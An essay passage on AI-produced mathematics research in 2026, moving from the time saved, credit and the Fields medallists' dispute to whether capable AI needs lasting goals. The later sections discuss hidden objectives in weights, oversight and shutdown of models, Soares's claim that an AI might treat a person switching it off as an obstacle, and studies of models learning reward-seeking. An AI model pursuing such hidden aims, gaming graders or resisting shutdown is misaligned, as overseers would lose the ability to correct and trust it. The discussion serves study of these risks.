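Bloom has objected to using his website as a measure of AI progress, because so many of the problems that AI solved there were obscure and had easy solutions. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance problem, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. Those three are probably better evidence of the value of AI mathematics than the total number solved.

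### Where the hours go

A model that speeds up theorem proving doesn't speed up the whole project by the same factor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a project takes 100 hours: 10 to choose the problem, 60 to prove the theorem and 30 to check the proof.

| Illustrative case | Choosing | Proving | Checking | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 | |
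| A model finds the proof in an hour | 10 | 1 | 30 | 41 | 2.4 times |
| Checking also gets faster | 10 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 6.25 times |
| The model's first two proofs are wrong | 10 | 3 | 90 | 103 | none |

The model makes the proving 60 times faster but the whole project only 2.4 times faster. An even faster model would hardly help, because choosing the problem and checking still take 40 hours, which limits the overall speed-up to 2.5 times. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Once proving takes an hour, speeding up the checking would save much more time. If checking took no time, choosing the problem would take up nearly all the remaining hours.

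The last row assumes that someone needs the full 30 hours to discover that each of the first two proofs is wrong. This is pessimistic, since a specialist can reject many bad proofs in minutes. But two wrong proofs for each right one is realistic, since that is roughly what people found among the answers that Aletheia's own checker had passed. Lean can bring a project closer to the third row.

Software development offers a larger-scale comparison. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that by October AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This fits the pattern in the table, but the 88 percent is a share of changes, not hours. A person may have spent a minute on one change and a week on another, so the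 figure doesn't measure how much time AI saved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave AI more credit in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's help increased during the autumn, or if progress would have slowed without it. The October report is older, but it drew on an internal index of capability that had been rising steadily, which is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

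### An hour to find, much longer to follow

After a proof is found, mathematicians spend some of their time understanding it. A computer scientist describes this in *Even more on AI and math*, an essay about a problem in theoretical computer science that he posed in 2015. He had worked on the problem and given it to others over the years, but nobody had solved it. When he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, it made only partial progress.

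His colleague Ryan O'Donnell then gave the problem to the same model. O'Donnell doesn't work in that area, but he suggested the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which would mean it almost certainly has no fast general algorithm. The model ran for nearly an hour and found a proof on its first attempt.

The proof was more than seven pages long. The man who had posed the problem struggled to see the intuition behind it or to keep all its notation in his head. He and O'Donnell had the AI look for faults in it, partly by working through many examples, and it found none. He thought the proof was probably correct. In the end he decided it was easiest to prove the theorem himself, and his version takes two pages and is slightly stronger.

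The model did extremely well on results and computing costs, settling in an hour a question that had been open for a decade. But it didn't save the researcher any time. The work took so long that he fell behind on other things, and most of what he now understands about the theorem comes from his own proof. He doesn't mention asking the model for a simpler argument, which might have spared him some of that work.

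The AI's proof still helped him, because it gave him a reason to return to the problem and he knew from it which answer to aim for. He doubts he could have found the short proof if he hadn't spent years proving related results, and he wonders whether he would have spent those years that way if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour. He also mentions a colleague, Dominik Peters, who already has a whole collection of AI-generated proofs and no time to write them up properly.

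### What solving a problem used to show

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three days earlier. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that AI companies are harming mathematics by racing to solve problems as a benchmark.

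The medallists argue that the solution of a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians studied these ideas, gave talks about them and simplified them until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say that when companies rush to announce solutions, nobody has time to isolate the new methods or credit the earlier work behind them. Ideas that an AI conceives also stay outside mathematics as people practise it unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. The medallists add that supervisors often give students a problem mainly so that the students learn from working on it.

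David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, explains in *The fall of the theorem economy* why the proxy worked for so long. Bessis made his name by proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. He thinks his real innovation was a pair of definitions in a separate preprint, which he never submitted to a journal. The definitions made that preprint's main theorem easy to prove, and one of them was the key ingredient in his proof of the conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

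This was unfair but did little harm, because the same person usually did both. A mathematician who solved a big conjecture had almost certainly come up with a new concept, so universities could hire people for their theorems and get the concepts too. Bessis argues that AI has broken this connection. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, similarly expected mathematicians to see more and more proofs that nobody reached through the usual reasoning.

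Some AI proofs do contain new ideas, such as the strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. But a machine-made proof, unlike one found by a person, may not be understood by anyone at first, so people then have to work out its ideas. Bloom did this with the disproof of Erdős's first serious problem. The model had built its sets from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom still describe all five solutions as undigested.

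### Is a settled question worth having anyway?

Najib Idrissi largely agrees with Bessis but thinks Bessis goes a little too far. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Idrissi writes that knowing a statement is true has value, sometimes enormous value, whether or not he finds the proof illuminating. If an AI settled a question about configuration spaces that had bothered him for years, he would certainly want to know the answer, but he wouldn't be satisfied until he understood what made it true.

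The argument is strongest where other people need the answer. *Math after AI*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that people who care about the applications of mathematics cannot ignore results that AI found. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always stops gains little from the proof being elegant. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, had accepted much of this two weeks before the declaration. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), he calls it absurd to deny that AI will help with problems that have direct and urgent applications, but he doubts that the rest of mathematics needs AI-generated proofs to multiply so fast.

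Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills more pages than any one person can absorb. He is right about existing practice, but the classification has specialists who understand its various parts, while many of OpenAI's autumn results may not yet have anyone who understands them.

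Timothy Gowers refused to sign the declaration for a different reason. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers counts himself among those the declaration seems to fault, and in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to telling so many colleagues that their temperament is mistaken. He does agree that people learn from problems they never solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the cubes, taking the differences between neighbours, and then the differences of those. He didn't prove the theorem, but he found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant sequence in which every term is n!.

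Much of this dispute is about whether people will work to understand results once AI has produced them. *Math after AI* is optimistic, because people have always invented abstractions that let the next generation learn in a few years what took centuries to find, and AI could help make its own results understandable in the same way. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, also thinks that human understanding can deepen even as the production of new mathematics depends on it less. But he warns that it could just as easily stall if universities don't change what they reward. Idrissi similarly argues that somebody has to find the useful results, connect them and explain them, and that universities have to give people time and recognition for this work.

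### Credit for what is left

Mathematicians at present get recognition mostly for papers. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But he finds it strange that mathematicians spent decades building institutions that reward output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to push for a different system of rewards.

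*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that mathematicians give up the "ownership culture", in which people build careers on being first and on lists of publications. Departments would judge candidates much more by talks, discussion and oral examination, and would also consider mentoring and collaborative work. This makes sense if a paper no longer shows that its author understands the subject. But it would take up more of experts' time, which the flood of AI proofs has already made scarce, and it could favour people who think fast in front of an audience.

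In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University proposes to keep judging papers but to credit authors only for what standard AI tools cannot reproduce. That might include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. Anything the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. Guo would apply the same baseline to every paper, so nobody would have to guess who had secretly used AI.

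The 2015 problem is a good test of this rule. ChatGPT proved the theorem, so nobody gets credit for the result itself. The man who posed the problem gets credit for choosing it. It is less clear whether O'Donnell deserves credit for his suggestion to try NP-hardness. That approach was one of only two likely ways to resolve the question, and a program could have tried both, but the model had failed without the suggestion.

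The rule is least helpful on the two-page proof. That proof is shorter and stronger than the model's, so its author seems to deserve credit. But ChatGPT might have produced the same proof if asked for a simpler one, or the next model might. He would then lose the credit, even though his work and the proof's usefulness to readers would be the same. To apply the rule, a committee would have to decide which model to use, how to prompt it and how long to let it try.

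Emanuele Viola, writing as Manu (2026) in *Using ai to certify novelty*, makes the related suggestion that authors could state that AI was unable to prove their results and share the failed conversation as evidence that the work was not trivial. In this case that evidence would have been misleading. Before O'Donnell tried, the man who posed the problem already had a conversation in which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed to solve it, and the same model then solved it for a colleague from outside the field. An oral examination would have avoided this difficulty, because he could have explained his two pages at a blackboard whatever the model could do.

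## Does this record show that capable AI needs no lasting goals of its own?

The man who posed the 2015 problem kept it in mind for years, and ChatGPT settled it in about an hour. Many of the other results came about in a similar way, which suggests an argument about AI in general:

1. AI models have produced valuable research results.
2. They produced them in episodes, each with an assigned task.
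3. A person held the aim that outlasted the episodes, or a scaffold stored it.
4. So an AI can be highly capable without lasting goals of its own.

The first step is solid because the argument depends only on ability, and the Fields Medallists complained about a lack of understanding. The second step mostly holds, although people sometimes assigned the task loosely. Sumner asked Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a better bound on the zeros instead. But Claude chose that smaller target within the session, and nothing suggests that it kept pursuing it afterwards.

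The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. We know who held the research objective because we know who picked the questions, but this doesn't show whether the model also had some other aim. Suppose a manager gives an employee a new assignment every morning. The manager holds the project's objective, but the employee may also want a promotion throughout every assignment. As long as good work helps with the promotion, the work looks the same with or without that ambition. Similarly, we can't tell from a correct proof what else a model might be pursuing.

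So the cases show that a model can do frontier mathematics while humans hold the *research* goal, which is a narrower claim than the fourth step. Whether the model also has goals of its own depends on what training put into it, and mathematicians' accounts of their chats contain almost nothing about that.

### Intelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler made the fullest case for the fourth step in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before any of these results. He objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals, and proposed looking at how people create AI systems through research and development and at the tasks those systems perform. Developing AI also consists of tasks, so AI can take over more and more of it. The result would be a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with agents as one product among many. Such a collection could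 eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and progress could speed up without any agent that rewrites itself.

His example of a safe service is translation. An AI translator needs very broad knowledge of the world, and it could become far better than any person while having no task beyond the document it is given.

Drexler also challenges *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. People who hold this view usually also accept the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Drexler points out that the orthogonality thesis weakens the case for instrumental convergence. If a highly intelligent system can have any goal, it can have a small, bounded one, and not every goal gives it a reason to seize anything.

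Bolzano looks a lot like what Drexler described, since its provers, verifier and summarizer each do one bounded job. The main difference is that Drexler expected people to build broad abilities by combining many specialised components, whereas in 2026 one general model often fills every role. If that model had a bad disposition, the verifier would share it with the prover whose work it checks.

Drexler's claim is about what capability requires. People might still build agents with lasting goals, and he lists making dangerous agents easier to develop among the risks of AI services. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he calls the importance of worries about agents "assumed, not debated". The essay raises the concern that anyone who can build a safe general AI could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods, whether or not the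 safe one was made of tools. That seems right, but it counts against relying on services for safety, not against the fourth step.

### Where an aim can persist

After an episode ends, an aim can persist in a person's mind, in a scaffold's files and loop, or in the model's *weights*. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model runs.

| Where the aim persists | Reading it | Editing it | Stopping it |
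|---|---|---|---|
| A person's mind | Ask, and hope for a full answer | Persuade the person | The person gives up, or others withdraw money and computing |
| A scaffold's files and loop | Open the files and the code | Change the text or the code | End the program |
| The model's weights | Infer it from behaviour and internal activity | Train the model further | Stop running every copy |

People's minds are hard to read. Alpöge, for example, kept his student plan to attack the Riemann hypothesis secret. But institutions have long experience with people who hide their ambitions, and one person can do only a limited amount of work in a day.

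A scaffold is much easier to inspect. Anyone with access can open Bolzano's documents or AutoMath's queue, delete an entry and start the next run without it. Inspection gets harder as the files grow, and a heavily used scaffold could produce notes as long as Claude's write-up of the Riemann proof. Models also write some of the files. In the Banach pipeline, agents update the run memory that later agents read, so a model with its own aim could in principle pass it on. Anyone checking a scaffold for goals therefore has to read the agents' notes as well as the instructions that people wrote.

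Lasting aims are hardest to rule out in a model's weights. A model keeps nothing from an episode once it ends, but the same weights run in the next one. A person who lost all their memories every night could still wake up every morning afraid of spiders, and a model could likewise start every episode with the same inclination.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests a vocabulary for such inclinations. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and particular contexts can activate it. One example is a robot's rule to grab any trash near the centre of its view. Training makes some patterns more influential and others less. On this account, a model could have many small patterns rather than one overall goal, and some of them might amount to a goal in the right situation.

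Nobody can yet reliably identify such patterns from a model's weights. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that overseers should ideally be able to ask about a model, including whether it has an objective that it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt's team at Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, plans to train a second model on many experiments with the first, so that it can answer such questions and support its answers with data.

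Editing the weights works better, at least for faults that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten such faults, including deception and flattery, in other models. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and checked its scores on safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But this process can't find and correct an aim that affects none of the scores.

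A company can easily stop a model if it has kept the weights private, but once it publishes them, anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

### Mathematics is an easy case

In mathematics, people may be able to hold the long-term goal while models work in short episodes because proofs are so easy to check. A person can have a model work for an hour, check the result and decide what to do next, and Lean can do much of the checking. Someone running a company or a public health campaign may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and has to keep adjusting to events in the meantime. That work is harder to divide into episodes that each end with a clear result.

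This objection limits the argument, but perhaps less than it seems to. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Yudkowsky means this as a warning, and compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is.

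If Yudkowsky is right about the methods, that supports Drexler's picture, because bounded, testable tasks would then cover a good part of AI research itself. The two men draw opposite lessons from much the same premise. Yudkowsky's warning also doesn't depend on whether today's models have lasting goals, because a model without any could help people build one that has them.

Some evidence suggests that bounded tasks work outside mathematics. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same safety tests as AI agents, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers'. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. But success was measured by a benchmark, which is partly why Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the faults they tested. They cite an argument that automated researchers are more dangerous on work that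 is hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement can miss errors. Their result extends the record from proofs to tests, but not to work whose success people have to judge for themselves.

Mathematics is also an easy case because it rarely gives a model an opportunity to misbehave on a large scale. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. The first of four steps in his plan for shaping an AI's motivations is to ensure that it follows instructions on safe inputs. A request to prove something about networks is nearly always a safe input, so a model that would pursue its own aims if it had a real chance might produce the same proof as one that wouldn't.

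The uneventful runs are still some evidence against strong, crude aims. A model with such aims would probably have strayed from its assigned task now and then, and people reading its output would have noticed. They would be much less likely to notice an aim that affects the model's behavior only when an opportunity arises.

### Will people stay in the loop?

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A *tool* in his sense works out which action scores best and shows the result to a person, while an *agent* also carries out the action. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons.

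One reason to remove the human from AI-assisted research is economic. Under Amdahl's law, a slow human step limits the speed of the whole process, so the AI's owner gains more by removing that step as the AI improves.

Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested, and they no longer had to be grandmasters. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

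Mathematicians seem to be moving in the same direction, and faster. In September 2025 Aaronson was correcting GPT-5 every few minutes. Less than a year later, OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture contained a lot of preparation but no mathematical lemma. But the rules of chess determine what counts as winning, so a chess team doesn't need anyone to decide its goal. In research, somebody has to decide whether a smaller theorem or a repaired conjecture is still worth having.

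Drexler considers the pressure to remove people weaker than it looks. He distinguishes taking part in the work from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do outside the central loop without slowing it down. For example, if a program makes one decision a minute and a person reviews its direction once a week, the review causes no delay as long as the program keeps running in the meantime. For the same reason, Drexler sees little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

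This is a good reply for basic research, where a week in the wrong direction wastes some computing. It is weaker in a trading firm or a war, where waiting a week to correct the program may be too late, and Drexler accepts that real-world applications raise different concerns. The arrangement also gives the person fairly weak control over the objective, because the program makes 10,080 decisions between reviews.

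Even if people stop directing the work, their goal can be written into a file in the scaffold, where it replaces a decision somebody used to make, without becoming the model's own goal. The economic argument is therefore a strong reason to expect less human direction, but a fairly weak reason to expect models with lasting goals.

The other reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that choosing actions can make a system more intelligent, because it can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Agents can also be proved to be at least as good as tools, because an agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, and it can do better whenever some other action helps. Gwern adds that the agent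 must have enough data to learn when acting is useless.

The results on AI research tasks support this, since Claude Opus 5.5 got its lead over human experts by designing each experiment based on the previous ones. But the proof compares systems by the actions available to them and doesn't consider how long their goals last. A chess program, for example, chooses all its moves but has no plans for the next game. Similarly, an AI could choose its own data, experiments and computing time to complete a task that someone else set and that has a fixed end date.

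### Stubbornness within one episode

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks capability and goals are harder to separate than this. His *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) responded to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want very much and asked when those who had expected AI to act as agents would change their minds.

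Soares argues that long tasks are hard because the world is large and full of surprises, and most plans run into obstacles. A system that took up a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a reliable system has to keep getting round obstacles and returning to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. In 2023, models were bad at long tasks and showed little of this behaviour, which he considered more or less the same fact.

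He then claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system pursues may not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people turned out to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and they invented birth control. If an AI that is very good at removing obstacles has the wrong target, it would treat a person who tries to switch it off as another obstacle.

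Three years later, the first claim has held up well. In the zeta case, Claude went back to the problem after 650 failed ideas, and the agents in Lackenby's project changed direction by themselves when their search for a counterexample stalled. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tried to measure such abilities with small artificial tests. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others.

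In some cases, though, models that could do the mathematics might not have kept at it without written instructions from people. Sumner had to tell Claude to try again, and OpenAI's prompt forbade its model to give up. Mathematics is also an easier setting than the world Soares has in mind, because a conjecture doesn't change while someone is trying to prove it.

The best reply to Soares is that a model's goal comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the task. A model asked to prove a statement works toward a proof, and the same model in the next chat will work toward a refutation if someone asks for one. A defender of Soares can answer that this still counts as wanting, and that he never said the wants would be hidden or beyond control. That seems a fair reading of his first claim. It makes the claim compatible with models that have no lasting goals, so the argument that AI is dangerous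 depends on his second claim.

The mathematical record is mildly reassuring on that second claim. Models often proved a weaker statement than the one they were given, or answered a badly worded question too literally, but these look like errors or shortcuts rather than the pursuit of a different goal. Outside mathematics, AI agents have exceeded their instructions within single tasks, so a short assignment doesn't by itself keep an AI within its instructions.

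A later reviewer, writing under Soares's essay, accepts his main point but finds it obvious. Investors who regret that AI can't yet run a company and people who are glad that it doesn't pursue long-term goals are reacting to the same fact, which companies are working hard to change. The reviewer denies that disaster follows and lists three ways to avoid it. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the task could take a form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people could choose not to build AIs that complete long tasks autonomously, and keep humans in the loop. Ryu's and Alpöge's ways of working are examples of the third.

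Yudkowsky and Soares have since restated their view in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AIs become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wishing it. Companies also want agents because their customers do. Researchers have begun to test claims like theirs about what training does to a model.

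### What training leaves behind

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. This can reinforce any trait that tends to accompany high scores, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trait appears in 20 percent of a model's attempts. Attempts with the trait succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. If training repeats behaviour in proportion to its success, the trait's share in the next round is

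0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52,

or about 23 percent. If the success rates stayed the same, it would reach about 91 percent after twenty rounds. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two terms:

change = Cov(score, trait) / average score + transmission.

The first term, selection, accounts for the whole change in the example. The second covers changes in the trait itself as it passes from one round to the next.

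*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation inside a language model. The researchers trained the model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems and tracked three features of its internal activity. At the start, one feature correlated with high scores, one with low scores and one with neither. The researchers removed the transmission term by fixing how they measured each feature, so that only selection could change its average. The initial correlation was associated with the direction in which a feature moved, but the size and path of the change varied. These features are very different from goals, though the same mechanism could act on goals too.

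Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, sets out a general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many kinds of task. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader wants and doing that.

When the same amount of training is spread over a hundred kinds of task instead of one, a trick that works on only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice, while a habit that helps a little on every kind benefits from all the training. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model of this process, finds that reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the training must be.

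The model depends on strong assumptions, described in the essay itself as partly unrealistic. Reward-seeking must give an advantage on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Every attempt must be either reward-seeking or not, and practice at one kind must never help with the other. A commenter points out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Varied training might therefore produce an AI with excellent general skills and no unusual aims.

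The experimental evidence is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader liked one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect didn't appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, as the simple model would suggest, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

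Reward-seeking would also be an unusual kind of lasting goal. The habit is in the weights, so it would recur in every episode, but the model may aim only for a good score on the current task and have no obvious reason to care what happens after that task. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as necessary for the more worrying case, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different aim, and notes that a reward-seeker might behave well after training.

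Training of this kind scores only what happens before grading, so it does not directly reinforce an aim that extends beyond the end of the episode. This is the best reason to think that models trained on bounded tasks will have bounded aims. Training could still reinforce a longer-term aim indirectly if that aim happened to accompany high scores. For example, a model that aimed to keep people using it might put more effort into every task. Longer training tasks would make lasting aims more likely, because a model scored on a month of work does better if it can keep the same aim for a month.
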